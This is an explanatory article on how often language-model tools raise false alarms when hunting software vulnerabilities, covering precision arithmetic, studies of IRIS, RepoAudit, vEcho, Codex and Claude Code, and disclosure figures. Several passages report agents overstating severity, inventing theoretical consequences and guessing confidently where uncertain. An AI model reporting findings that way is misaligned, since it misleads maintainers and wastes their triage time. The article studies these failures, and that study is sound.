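# How accurate are language models at finding software vulnerabilities? False alarms, maintainers' responses and verification

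## What counts as a false alarm, and how is precision measured?

A software vulnerability is a defect in a program that an attacker could use to cause harm, for example by reading private data, running commands on somebody else's machine or taking a service offline. Security researchers have long looked for vulnerabilities by hand and with automatic tools. They now also use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can read source code, run programs and report suspected flaws. Models produce these reports quickly and cheaply, but somebody then has to check which flaws are real. This work usually falls to a maintainer, a person, often a volunteer, who is responsible for a software project and decides what gets fixed and published.

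A finding, or candidate, is a suspected flaw that a tool has reported and nobody has yet confirmed. A false alarm, or false positive, is a finding that turns out not to be a vulnerability. Published figures for how often language models raise false alarms vary widely, partly because the tools and the code they searched differ, and partly because researchers count different things under the same name.

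### How a report becomes a fix

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, divides the usual disclosure process into six phases in its guide *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. A finder discovers a flaw. A reporter, often the same person, describes it to the vendor, the maintainer or a third-party coordinator. The recipient validates the report and ranks it against other work. The vendor then prepares a fix, the parties publish an advisory, and whoever runs the software installs the update. Phases can repeat. According to CERT/CC, each recipient may need to validate a report independently. One false alarm about a shared library can therefore take up several teams' time.

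Triage means checking whether a report is real, how serious it is and whether it is already known. In *Security bugs*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, the developers of the kernel, the core of the operating system, ask for the range of affected versions, a description with traces of the problem, and a reproducer, meaning a way to trigger the flaw and confirm that it happened. Many projects call an input or small program that does this a proof of concept. The kernel developers do not regard an issue as a security bug if nobody can reproduce it.

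A recognised vulnerability can then receive a CVE, a public identifier for the flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisations that may assign one include software suppliers, open-source projects, research groups and companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports. The supplier of the affected product normally gets the first chance to assign one. If a flaw is already public and the supplier does not respond within 72 hours, a body higher up in the programme decides whether a vulnerability exists and who should assign the identifier. If the supplier has no numbering authority and will not ask for an identifier, the discoverer can request one from MITRE, a non-profit that acts as an authority of last resort, provided the claim is unique and valid. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE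 Program, Says CISA* (2026) gives 48,171 CVEs for 2025 and quotes a forecast of 70,135 for 2026.

A CVE is good evidence that a finding was real, but it isn't proof, though evaluations often treat it as such. The threshold for assigning one is "reasonable evidence", and the CVE Program tells an authority that cannot reach a clear decision to lean towards assigning. Authorities can later reject a published record because no vulnerability exists or because it duplicates another. The lack of a CVE is also weak evidence that a finding was false, since the Linux kernel's security team neither assigns CVEs nor requires them for fixes. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets further conditions for AI companies that want to assign CVEs to what their models find. The companies must supply reproducible evidence, have a human validate it and check for duplicates,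 and they may not assign a CVE where the vulnerable set-up has no meaningful relevance to real-world security.

### What each kind of tool hands over

Static analysis examines code for flaws without running it. Some tools match code against known bad patterns, while others trace data from a source that an attacker controls, such as a web form, to a sensitive operation, such as a database query. These tools cope well with large projects, but they depend heavily on hand-written rules and on models of what each function does (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*). The maintainer receives a location and perhaps a path through the code, but no evidence that the program can follow that path in practice. *RealVuln*, a comparison of security scanners (Pellew and Raza, 2026), reports that evaluations by NIST, the US standards institute, found only 8–30%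 of tool warnings relevant to security.

Fuzzing runs the program on many unexpected inputs and uses an automatic test called an oracle, such as a memory-error detector, to detect failures. Each result includes the input that caused the crash, so the maintainer can reproduce it, though the crash may be an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability. Fuzzing also misses flaws that the oracle can't detect. For example, a fuzzer that only detects crashes would miss a web page that shows one customer another customer's invoice.

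A language model agent is a model inside a harness, the software that gives it files, tools, tests and rules for what counts as success. Two general-purpose examples, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, can inspect a repository, run commands, edit files and work through several steps from a plain-language instruction. An agent can read comments and documentation, and it can find a missing permission check even when nobody has written a rule to detect it. It reports its findings as a written argument, sometimes with a proof of concept, and the argument can be just as fluent when it is wrong.

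Many systems combine the methods. In IRIS, which Li and colleagues tested, a language model labels the sources and sinks in a project, the static analyser CodeQL searches for paths between them, and the model then reviews those paths to remove false ones. Other systems use agents throughout. According to *In the last 3-4 months, AI models have made an immense jump*, a post on a security researcher's blog, a first pass produces hundreds of mostly incomplete reports for an average project, and a second agent then tries to work out how an input could reach each location.

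Two competitions run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, show how language models joined the older tools. In the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016, automatic systems attacked and patched simplified programs with techniques such as fuzzing and symbolic execution, which works out logically what inputs would drive a program down a given path. The AI Cyber Challenge of 2023–2025 used real open-source software and language models, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes one competing system. The contest still relied on fuzzing, and its organisers adopted an existing fuzzing framework, OSS-Fuzz, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automatic repair in that contest.

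### Four measures from one table

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (named blocks of code), and 10 of them are vulnerable. A tool checks every function, catches 9 of the 10, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,990, or about 499.

| | Vulnerable | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags it | 9 (true positives, TP) | 499 (false positives, FP) | 508 |
| Tool does not flag it | 1 (false negative, FN) | 9,491 (true negatives, TN) | 9,492 |
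| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of reported findings that are real | TP / (TP + FP) | 9 / 508 = 1.8% |
| False discovery rate | Share of reported findings that are false | FP / (TP + FP) | 499 / 508 = 98.2% |
| Recall | Share of the real vulnerabilities that the tool reports | TP / (TP + FN) | 9 / 10 = 90% |
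| False positive rate | Share of harmless items that the tool wrongly flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 499 / 9,990 = 5.0% |

The false discovery rate is one minus precision. The false positive rate has a different denominator, which is all the harmless code, most of which the tool did not flag. For this tool, the false positive rate is 5% and the false discovery rate is 98%. Published work regularly calls both of them "the false positive rate".

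Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) uses "true positive rate" to mean precision. Semgrep, a company that sells static-analysis tools, reported a rate of 22% for Claude Code on one class of access-control flaw, where 13 of its 59 findings were correct. "True positive rate" normally means recall, which Semgrep could not calculate because nobody knew how many vulnerabilities the 11 applications contained. The company acknowledged that it could not accurately measure what the tools missed. Its overall "false positive rate" of 86% for Claude Code is likewise a false discovery rate, the share of findings that were wrong. Pellew and Raza use "false positive rate" in both this sense and the standard one in the same paper. Their introduction cites a rate of 99.5% for one scanner vendor's command-injection findings, which is a share of findings,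 while their benchmark includes harmless code from which to compute the standard false positive rate.

A test set must include safe code to measure false alarms, because otherwise models have nothing to flag wrongly. In one benchmark, 120 of the 796 entries are traps, pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) tested models only on vulnerable functions. As the paper points out, this made precision 100% by construction, so the figure doesn't show how often the models raise false alarms.

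Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real project. When Li and colleagues scored tools against known vulnerabilities, they counted any other warning involving the same files as false, though they conceded that some could in theory be real flaws nobody had found. Precision measured this way may be somewhat too low. For 24 live projects, they did not measure recall. They checked a sample of each tool's warnings and reported the fraction that were false, which they correctly called a sampled false discovery rate.

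### Why rare flaws produce mostly false alarms

In the example, the tool has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, but under 2% of what it reports is real. This is because of the base rate, the share of items that were vulnerable to begin with. Harmless functions outnumber vulnerable ones by 999 to 1, so a 5% error rate on the harmless functions produces far more false alarms than there are real findings. For half of its findings to be real, the tool could raise only 9 false alarms among 9,990 harmless functions, a false positive rate of 0.09%.

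Li and colleagues spent more than 150 person-hours examining 355 warnings and classifying what had gone wrong in them, or roughly 25 minutes per warning. At that pace, the 508 findings would take a maintainer about 215 hours, or 24 hours per real vulnerability.

Accuracy, the share of all items that a tool classifies correctly, doesn't show any of this. The example tool is 95% accurate, but a tool that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) similarly warns that when one item in 100 is vulnerable, a model that calls everything secure is useless despite being 99% accurate.

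The reasoning is much older than language models. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a paper from another field, traces the base-rate fallacy to work by Bar-Hillel in 1980. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at XBOW, which builds AI agents for security testing, applied the same reasoning to AI tools at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. His slides, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, use the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He added that "Vulnerabilities are rare!" and proposed using ordinary, non-AI code to check the evidence that an agent supplies.

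Precision figures therefore do not carry over from one body of code to another. If 1,000 of the 10,000 functions were vulnerable, the same tool would report 900 real flaws and 450 false ones, and its precision would be 67%. Pellew and Raza drew their benchmark from applications that programmers had deliberately made vulnerable for teaching and contests, and chose them partly for their high density of flaws. A scanner's precision is likely to be higher on that benchmark than on mature production code, even if its error rates are the same on both.

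The example is simplified, because an agent usually picks places to look instead of returning 10,000 separate verdicts. Nobody records how many harmless places it considered and passed over, so an agent's false positive rate often has no agreed denominator. Precision can still be measured, because it only requires someone to check the findings.

### What a filter can do

Since discovery alone gives low precision, most systems put a check after it. The check may be a test case, a second model or a human reviewer, and the arithmetic is the same for each. Let p be the share of findings that are real. Let s be the share of real findings that the filter keeps, and f the share of false ones that it lets through. Then:

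precision after the filter = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

recall after the filter = s × recall before it

With 1,000 findings, p = 0.2, s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the filter keeps 180 of the 200 real findings and 80 of the 800 false ones. Precision rises from 20% to 69%, because 180 of the remaining 260 findings are real. The filter also discards 20 real vulnerabilities, a tenth of those found.

How much the filter improves precision depends on the ratio of s to f, which is 9 here. Before the filter there was one real finding for every four false ones, and afterwards there are nine real for every four false. A filter that keeps half of everything, real or not, has a ratio of 1 and leaves precision unchanged, although it halves the number of findings to check. The proportion of real findings before filtering matters as much as the filter. Applied to the 508 findings above, the same filter would leave about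 8 real ones among 58, a precision of 14%.

A second filter would multiply the ratio again if its errors were independent of the first one's. That is a strong assumption, because whatever let a false finding pass the first filter may also let it pass the second. In a chain of filters, s and f for each one therefore have to be measured on the findings that reached it.

In practice, f is easier to measure than s. Anyone who triages a system's final reports will see the false alarms that got through the filter. To find the real vulnerabilities it discarded, someone has to review the rejected reports or run the system on code with known flaws. An evaluation that gives only the precision of the surviving reports doesn't show how many real vulnerabilities the filter removed.

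### Ways a finding can fail

All of these formulas depend on someone first sorting the findings into real and false. A maintainer may find a report unsatisfactory for at least seven reasons, and in two of those cases the vulnerability is real.

| The finding is | Is there a defect? | Is there a vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | No, the code or behaviour described does not exist | No |
| Technically wrong | No, the code exists but does not behave as claimed | No |
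| Unreachable | Yes, but no attacker can get to it under realistic conditions | No |
| Documented behaviour | No, the software does what its makers intended | No |
| A bug without security effect | Yes | No |
| A duplicate | Yes | Yes, but already reported or fixed |
| Exaggerated | Yes | Yes, but less serious than claimed |

Technical errors can be hard to expose because the suspicious code does exist. One of Pellew and Raza's traps is a login function that passes a user's input to a database library. It resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command, but the library automatically keeps the input separate from the command. Semgrep's reviewers found that Claude Code often made this kind of mistake, recommending protection for queries that were already safe. They counted such advice as false, but less bad than other false alarms because the change would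 harden the code. Agents that can run commands still make technical errors. Dolan-Gavitt showed one that was reading its own machine's password file because of a quoting mistake in its command.

Whether a flaw counts as reachable, or a behaviour as intended, depends on what the project promises to protect. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, sets out what the kernel developers promise. It excludes attacks that need billions of attempts, problems that appear only in combinations of hardware that do not exist, and anything done by a root user, who already has full control of the machine. Dolan-Gavitt gives an example from web software. The applications on many home storage devices deliberately let their users read any file on the server, so an agent that proves it can read a planted file there has not found a vulnerability.

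Precision figures depend most on how ordinary bugs are counted. The CVE Program tells its authorities that behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. In the Linux kernel, a crash caused by mounting a malicious disk image counts as an ordinary bug, because mounting a disk already requires administrator rights. Most reports that come through the kernel's security team turn out to be ordinary bugs. In a patch to the kernel's *Documentation*, Willy Tarreau (2026) linked the rise in security reports to automated tools and proposed the written rules to separate vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. If 40 of 100 findings are vulnerabilities, 30 are ordinary bugs and 30 are wrong, precision is 40% when only vulnerabilities count and 70% when any genuine defect does. Both conventions are defensible, so a precision figure is hard to use if the convention isn't reported.

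Duplicate reports are similarly hard to classify, because a tool that reports a known flaw is correct but gives the maintainer no new information. The kernel's security team finds that several researchers regularly report the same AI-assisted discovery at once, often on the same day, and that a significant part of all reports concern bugs that have already been fixed. An evaluation on old code with known flaws would count all of these reports as successes.

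Exaggeration distorts priorities even when the defect is real. The kernel developers complain of AI-written reports that go to great lengths "inventing theoretical consequences". In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the security company Irregular saw agents overstate severity and produce false positives when they had no clear signal of success. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025), a study of models that rank known vulnerabilities by urgency, found that every model tested tended to rate them too high. The study calls these overratings "false positives", which gives the term another meaning, since all the vulnerabilities are real.

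Sorting findings into these categories requires judgment, and judges disagree. For example, letting users read any file on the server is a serious flaw in an online shop but a feature of a home storage device. When a supplier determines that its own product has a vulnerability, the CVE Program says its numbering authorities should generally agree, but it still expects disputes.

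## How often are the tools wrong in controlled studies, and why?

In controlled studies from 2025 and 2026, most findings from language-model tools were false alarms. For tools built for the task, the share of wrong findings ranged from about 60% to 100%. General-purpose coding agents did no better in 2025, but in a 2026 test only about a fifth of one agent's findings were wrong. These figures are all false discovery rates, but the researchers counted errors in different ways.

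### Two tests from 2025

Semgrep tested coding agents on open-source web applications written in Python. It ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and Codex with OpenAI's o4-mini, and its security researchers reviewed the findings, counting only vulnerabilities as correct. Claude Code found 46 real vulnerabilities and Codex found 21. Codex's false discovery rate was 82%, close to the 86% given above for Claude Code. Results also varied between runs. When Semgrep gave an agent the same prompt and application three times, the agent reported 3, 6 and then 11 distinct findings.

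Security researcher Sean Heelan measured this variation in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), using a single flaw he had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory that it has released. He gave OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines of the surrounding code and asked it 100 times to look for flaws of this type. It reported the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. Heelan counted another 28 reports as false, so about 22% of the bug reports were right (his totals add up to slightly more than 100). Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

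At that rate, someone who ran o3 ten times would have a 57% chance of seeing the flaw at least once, and would have about three false reports to read. Heelan had made the task easier by choosing the right code and naming the type of flaw. When he supplied about 12,000 lines instead, o3 found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. Among those runs, however, he noticed a report of a different use-after-free that he hadn't known about. It was real and became CVE-2025-37899.

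### Specialised tools on whole projects

Li and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far. In the version of January 2026 they tested five specialised tools that combine a language model with program analysis:

- RepoAudit uses several agents to follow data from function to function in C and C++ code.
- KNighter has a model read the fix for an old flaw and write a static-analysis rule that should catch similar ones.
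- IRIS, described above, has a model label the inputs and dangerous operations in a Java project for CodeQL.
- LLMDFA uses agents to trace every path between such points in Java code.
- INFERROI looks for Java resources, such as open files, that a program never releases.

They compared these with two traditional analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep's rule-based scanner. To measure recall, they used 222 known vulnerabilities, 64 in the Linux kernel's C code and 158 in Java projects. To estimate false alarms, they ran the tools on 24 live projects, or large parts of projects, including sections of the Linux kernel, the text editor Vim and the Jenkins build server. Two of the authors then checked up to ten warnings per tool per project by hand, 385 in all, judging each against the type of flaw the tool was looking for. Several of those types, such as memory leaks and null-pointer errors, are often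 ordinary bugs, so some of the warnings counted as correct may have had no security effect.

| Tool | Language | Known flaws found | Checked warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit | C/C++ | 27 of 64 | 65 of 67 (97%) |
| KNighter | C/C++ | 0 of 64 | 29 of 29 (100%) |
| CodeQL | C/C++ | 0 of 64 | 29 of 34 (85%) |
| Semgrep | C/C++ | 0 of 64 | 12 of 13 (92%) |
| IRIS | Java | 38 of 108 | 101 of 107 (94%) |
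| LLMDFA | Java | 0 of 42 | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| INFERROI | Java | 31 of 50 | 28 of 30 (93%) |
| CodeQL | Java | 22 of 158 | 48 of 53 (91%) |
| Semgrep | Java | 7 of 108 | 37 of 37 (100%) |

The paper reports an average recall of 21% for C/C++ and 34% for Java among the language-model tools, though some tools found a good share of the flaws and others found none. The researchers also made RepoAudit's task easier on the known flaws by specifying exactly which operations its search should start and end with.

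The misses by the other C/C++ tools show why that help mattered. One kernel function reserves memory for a network packet by calling `dev_alloc_skb`, then returns early without releasing it. CodeQL's standard rules recognise general-purpose memory-allocation functions such as `malloc` but not this kernel-specific one, so CodeQL never checked whether the memory was released. Li and colleagues traced 62 of CodeQL's 64 misses, and every miss by Semgrep and KNighter, to mismatches of this kind.

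The better language-model tools found more of the known flaws than the traditional tools did, but they were no more precise on live projects. Precision was 3% for RepoAudit and 6% for IRIS, compared with 15% for CodeQL on C/C++ and 9% on Java.

Ten warnings per project is a small sample, though, so the estimates are rough. For example, reviewers judged 6 of the 10 CodeQL warnings they checked in gpac, a multimedia program, to be false. Yet 4,827 of CodeQL's 6,345 warnings for gpac, or 76%, came from a single convention in its code. Certain functions never return a null pointer when used as intended, so the programmers don't check for one, and CodeQL flagged each missing check. RepoAudit's model accounted for the convention and raised no such warnings.

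### What newer models changed

Most of those tools used models from 2023 and 2024. In a later revision, Li and colleagues reran all five with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and added two general-purpose agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also added two more traditional analysers and increased the number of known flaws to 265. The general-purpose agents had the highest recall.

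On the live projects, 9 of Codex's 44 warnings were false, a false discovery rate of 20%. For Claude Code, 103 of 131 were false, or 79%. Codex searched files and ran other tools about 32 times per warning, and Claude Code about 21 times. Li and colleagues suggest that this extra checking helps to explain the gap, but the two agents also differ in model and harness, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. Codex cost more per warning ($2.93 against $1.77) but less per real finding (roughly $3.70 against $8.30).

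A newer model's effect on an existing tool depended on the model's role in that tool. With GPT-4, IRIS raised 2,789 warnings on 12 live Java projects, and 94% of those checked were false. With GPT-5.4, it raised 268 warnings, and 79% were false. The 57 real findings with GPT-5.4 all came from three projects where IRIS was looking for path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. All 107 warnings on the other projects were false.

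INFERROI raised 449 warnings on three projects with GPT-4 and 1,068 with GPT-5.4, and 96% of those checked were false. According to Li and colleagues, a better model reduced errors in the steps it carried out, but the rest of each tool's workflow still limited the result.

Codex's false discovery rate of 20% is far below the 82% that Semgrep measured for Codex in 2025. Not all of the improvement can be attributed to the model, because Semgrep tested web applications for different types of flaw. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so these results are probably a poor guide to current performance.

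### An AI agent as the judge

Li and colleagues sampled 6,442 warnings for the revision, up from 385. These were too many to check by hand, so they had Codex decide whether each one was real, including the ones Codex itself had raised. Codex judged 5,896 of them (92%) false. People then checked 355 of these verdicts and agreed with about 94%.

Even with an error rate of 6% in the verdicts, the great majority of the warnings would still be false alarms. If the rate were the same for rejected and accepted warnings, about 330 of the rejected warnings would be real and about 30 of the accepted ones would be false. The share of real findings would rise from 8% to 13%.

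Results for individual tools are less certain, especially for Codex, which also judged its own warnings. If it misread a function when writing a report, it may have misread the function in the same way when judging the report. The 94% agreement across all the tools does not rule this out for Codex's 44 warnings. If five of the 35 warnings it accepted were wrong, its false discovery rate would be 32% instead of 20%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may contain model biases.

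Two results for Spark, a small Java web framework, are worth rechecking. In January, the human reviewers rejected all 7 of IRIS's warnings about it, but in the revision, Codex accepted all 11 that IRIS raised with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have found real flaws that GPT-4 had missed, or Codex may have been more lenient than the human reviewers. The study also ran each configuration only once, and the tests by Semgrep and Heelan show how much results can vary between runs.

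### vEcho and IRIS on one benchmark

Li, Dutta and Naik (2024) tested their tool, IRIS, on CWE-Bench-Java, a benchmark they built from 120 Java projects that average 300,000 lines of code. Each project has one labelled vulnerability of one of four types, such as path traversal or code injection. IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 of the 120 vulnerabilities, and CodeQL found 27. IRIS's average false discovery rate was 84.82%, about five points lower than CodeQL's.

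In *vEcho*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reported much better results on the same benchmark. Their system collects alerts from CodeQL, Coverity (a commercial analyser) and its own scanning agent. A second agent investigates each alert and can open other files, read the project's configuration, search the web and consult notes from earlier cases. Whether the alert is real or false, the system can use the verdict to look for similar code elsewhere. vEcho found 78 of the 120 vulnerabilities (65%), against 45.83% for IRIS, and Jiang and colleagues reported a "false positive rate" of 59.78%.

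That figure is an average of false discovery rates across projects. For each project in which vEcho reported any paths, Jiang and colleagues calculated the share of those paths that missed the labelled vulnerable code. They then averaged these shares.

This kind of average can differ a lot from the share of all reports that are wrong. Suppose a tool makes one report in one project, which is correct, and 100 reports in another, of which 99 are wrong. The average of the two projects' error rates, 0% and 99%, is 49.5%, but 98% of all the reports are wrong.

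The labels also inflate vEcho's count of false alarms. vEcho found 37 vulnerabilities that the benchmark didn't list but that Jiang and colleagues confirmed by hand. They counted all 37 as false alarms to keep the comparison with IRIS strict.

In other respects the comparison favours vEcho. Jiang and colleagues copied IRIS's results from the earlier paper instead of running IRIS again. IRIS had used a preview version of GPT-4, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, while vEcho used the newer GPT-4.1. The tests in which they removed parts of vEcho are more informative because the model stayed the same.

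| Version | Known flaws found, of 120 | Average false discovery rate per project |
|---|---|---|
| vEcho, complete | 78 | 59.78% |
| Without the search for similar flaws | 62 | 55.51% |
| Without the tools and memory | 49 | 84.97% |
| GPT-4.1 alone, judging the initial alerts | 34 | 86.45% |

Without its tools and memory, vEcho raised false alarms about as often as IRIS did. Nearly all of its gain in precision therefore came from the tools and memory, which let the model look beyond the alert itself. The search for similar flaws found 16 more known vulnerabilities but made precision slightly worse.

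### Causes that researchers have measured

The vEcho result is good evidence that missing context causes false alarms, because removing the context brought the false alarms back. But Jiang and colleagues removed the tools and the memory together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

For the revision, Li and colleagues worked out categories of mistakes by hand and then had Codex assign each of the 5,896 false alarms to one of them. The table gives the totals for all tools, with Claude Code and CodeQL for comparison.

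| Main error | All tools | Claude Code | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated harmless code as a risky input or operation | 3,734 (63%) | 43 (42%) | 114 (16%) |
| Missed context in other functions or files | 861 (15%) | 20 (19%) | 252 (36%) |
| Missed a guard, such as a safety check or clean-up step | 543 (9%) | 19 (18%) | 66 (9%) |
| Followed a route that the program's structure rules out | 401 (7%) | 15 (15%) | 110 (16%) |
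| Ignored conditions that make the route impossible | 247 (4%) | 3 (3%) | 142 (20%) |
| Misunderstood a language feature or data type | 106 (2%) | 3 (3%) | 20 (3%) |
| Departed from the instructions | 4 (0.1%) | 0 | 0 |

The largest category includes some elementary mistakes. A Linux sound driver, written in C, had a variable named `new` that held a small number. In C++, a related language, `new` is the command that reserves memory. The model took the variable for a pointer to reserved memory and warned that the pointer might be empty. IRIS produced many false alarms because it treated `Map.put`, a routine Java operation that stores a value in a table, as dangerous.

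Errors of context are harder to avoid. Claude Code reported a memory leak in a function that can fail and return without releasing a block of memory. The function that calls it releases the block when this happens, but that code is elsewhere, and Claude Code didn't take it into account. In Vim, a model combined two functions with the same name, one written for Windows and the other for the Haiku operating system. No single copy of the program contains both, so the sequence of events in the report could never happen.

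Missed guards were more common among the language-model tools than the overall figure suggests. They made up more than 15% of the false alarms in 7 of the 12 combinations of tool and model that Li and colleagues tested. In a typical case, an attacker's text does reach a dangerous operation, but only after a function along the way has removed the dangerous characters.

It is much more certain that these causes exist than which of them is most common. In the January version, where people did all the classifying, missing context was the most common cause, at 37% of false alarms, and misidentified code accounted for 19%. In the revision, missing context accounted for 15% and misidentified code for 63%. The mix of tools explains part of the change, because IRIS with GPT-4 produced nearly a third of the false alarms in the larger sample, and 88% of those came from misidentified code. Without that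 combination, the share for misidentified code falls to 52%.

The classification rule also affects how many false alarms are attributed to each cause. Many false alarms involve several mistakes, and in the revision each was classified by whichever mistake came first in a fixed order. Misidentified code was at the top of that order, so every false alarm that included it went into that category, even if there were other mistakes. People who checked 425 of Codex's classifications agreed with 88% of them, and most of the disagreements concerned reports with more than one cause.

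### Causes that remain conjecture

Prompts that presume a flaw exists might also cause false alarms, because a model asked to find the vulnerability in a file may report one even if there is none. This is plausible, but neither Li and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested it by changing only the prompt's wording. The four reports that departed from the instructions aren't evidence against it, since a model that reports a flaw because the prompt presumes one is following its instructions. Heelan told o3 to prefer reporting nothing over reporting a false positive, and still counted 28 false reports. He didn't compare results with and without that instruction, and said he did not know whether it helped.

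Error rates may depend on the answers a model is allowed to give as well as on the question it is asked. IRIS asks its model to return true or false for each path, with no option for "not sure". In Li, Dutta and Naik's worked example, GPT-4 wrote that it would be "speculative" to confirm a vulnerability from the evidence it had, but then answered true. The vulnerability was real, so the guess counted as correct on the benchmark.

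Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that incentives like this one explain why models in general state falsehoods with confidence. The first part of their argument concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is roughly at least twice its error rate on the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. Where the facts follow no pattern, as with strangers' birthdays, the model cannot tell which statements are valid, so some false statements are unavoidable even if the training text contains no errors.

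The second part concerns the training and testing that follow. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so a model scores higher on average if it always guesses. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in an exam. They want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

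In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala proposed giving one point for a correct answer, none for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If an error loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 75%.

A benchmark that counts only the known flaws a tool finds does not penalize false alarms. Jiang and colleagues tried different models inside vEcho on ten projects. Two of the models, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen3 8B, each found six of the ten known flaws, so such a benchmark would have scored them equally, but their average false discovery rates were 53% and 87%, respectively. Jiang and colleagues observed that the weaker models tended to accept alerts as real.

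That doesn't show that training incentives cause false alarms in security reports. Vempala, a co-author of the paper, described the work as "entirely theoretical", and its examples are birthdays and dissertation titles. Many of the errors that Li and colleagues classified also look different from a made-up birthday, because the deciding fact was in another file and a model with better tools could have looked it up.

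XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* offers another explanation but gives no measurements. It says that a model matches code and server responses to flaws it has seen described before, and cannot observe what the system actually does. XBOW, which sells a product that automatically tests such guesses, adds that a smarter model won't fix this. The results for IRIS partly contradict that claim, since its false discovery rate fell from 94% to 79% when only the model changed.

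### Do benchmark results carry over to real code?

IRIS with GPT-4 offers the clearest comparison because researchers tested it on both a benchmark and live projects. Its precision was about 15% on CWE-Bench-Java and 6% on the live projects that Li and colleagues chose. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the benchmark figure is averaged across projects and counts unlabelled flaws as false alarms, while people checked whether each sampled warning from the live projects was correct. Counting unlabelled flaws as false alarms should have lowered the benchmark figure, so the real drop may be larger.

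Given the base rates, a drop in precision is expected, because every project in CWE-Bench-Java contains at least one vulnerability of the type the tool is looking for, while an up-to-date live project may contain none. Li and colleagues picked live projects with a history of the relevant type of flaw, so precision on ordinary software could be even lower.

The answers may also have been in the models' training data, because the vulnerabilities in CWE-Bench-Java are public, some since 2018, and their descriptions and fixes are easy to find online. Jiang and colleagues removed project names, version history and CVE numbers before running vEcho, mainly to stop its web search from finding the answers, but this does not erase anything GPT-4.1 had learned about the same code in training.

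Li and colleagues had the same problem with their known flaws. They read the models' logs and found no sign that a model had relied on a published description of a flaw, although a model could use what it remembers without mentioning it. For 21 of the 24 live projects, they used versions newer than August 2025, when the training data of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ends, but much of the code in those versions was written before then.

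Some tools cannot be applied to many new flaws. *QLCoder* (2025), which presents a system that writes CodeQL queries, also tests IRIS on 65 vulnerabilities published in 2025. IRIS supported the type of flaw for only 24 of them, and it ran out of memory on 9 of those before returning a result.

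## How often are findings wrong in real projects, and who decides?

Outside controlled studies, security firms or the maintainers themselves usually check findings, and their results can differ widely. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported that 94% of the findings that outside firms had reviewed were valid. Three days later, an Anthropic scanner sent 45 suspected vulnerabilities to curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks. curl's maintainers accepted 5 of them, or 11%. Most of this gap depends on whether an ordinary bug counts as a correct finding.

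### Anthropic's disclosure dashboard

Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. Much of this work has relied on Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected organisations in April 2026 because it was so good at finding flaws. Anthropic (2026) has a public dashboard that shows the number of findings at each stage between discovery and repair. The figures below are for 2 November 2026 and cover a year of searching.

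| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 | 37% of all reports |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 | 63% of all reports |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 | 71% of all reports |
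| Patched | 629 | 12% of all reports |

The candidates include crashes as well as suspected vulnerabilities. Anthropic has engaged six security research firms to review candidates. A firm tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. The firms rejected 367 of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed, a false discovery rate of 5.8%. The lowest rate in the controlled studies above was 20%, for Codex.

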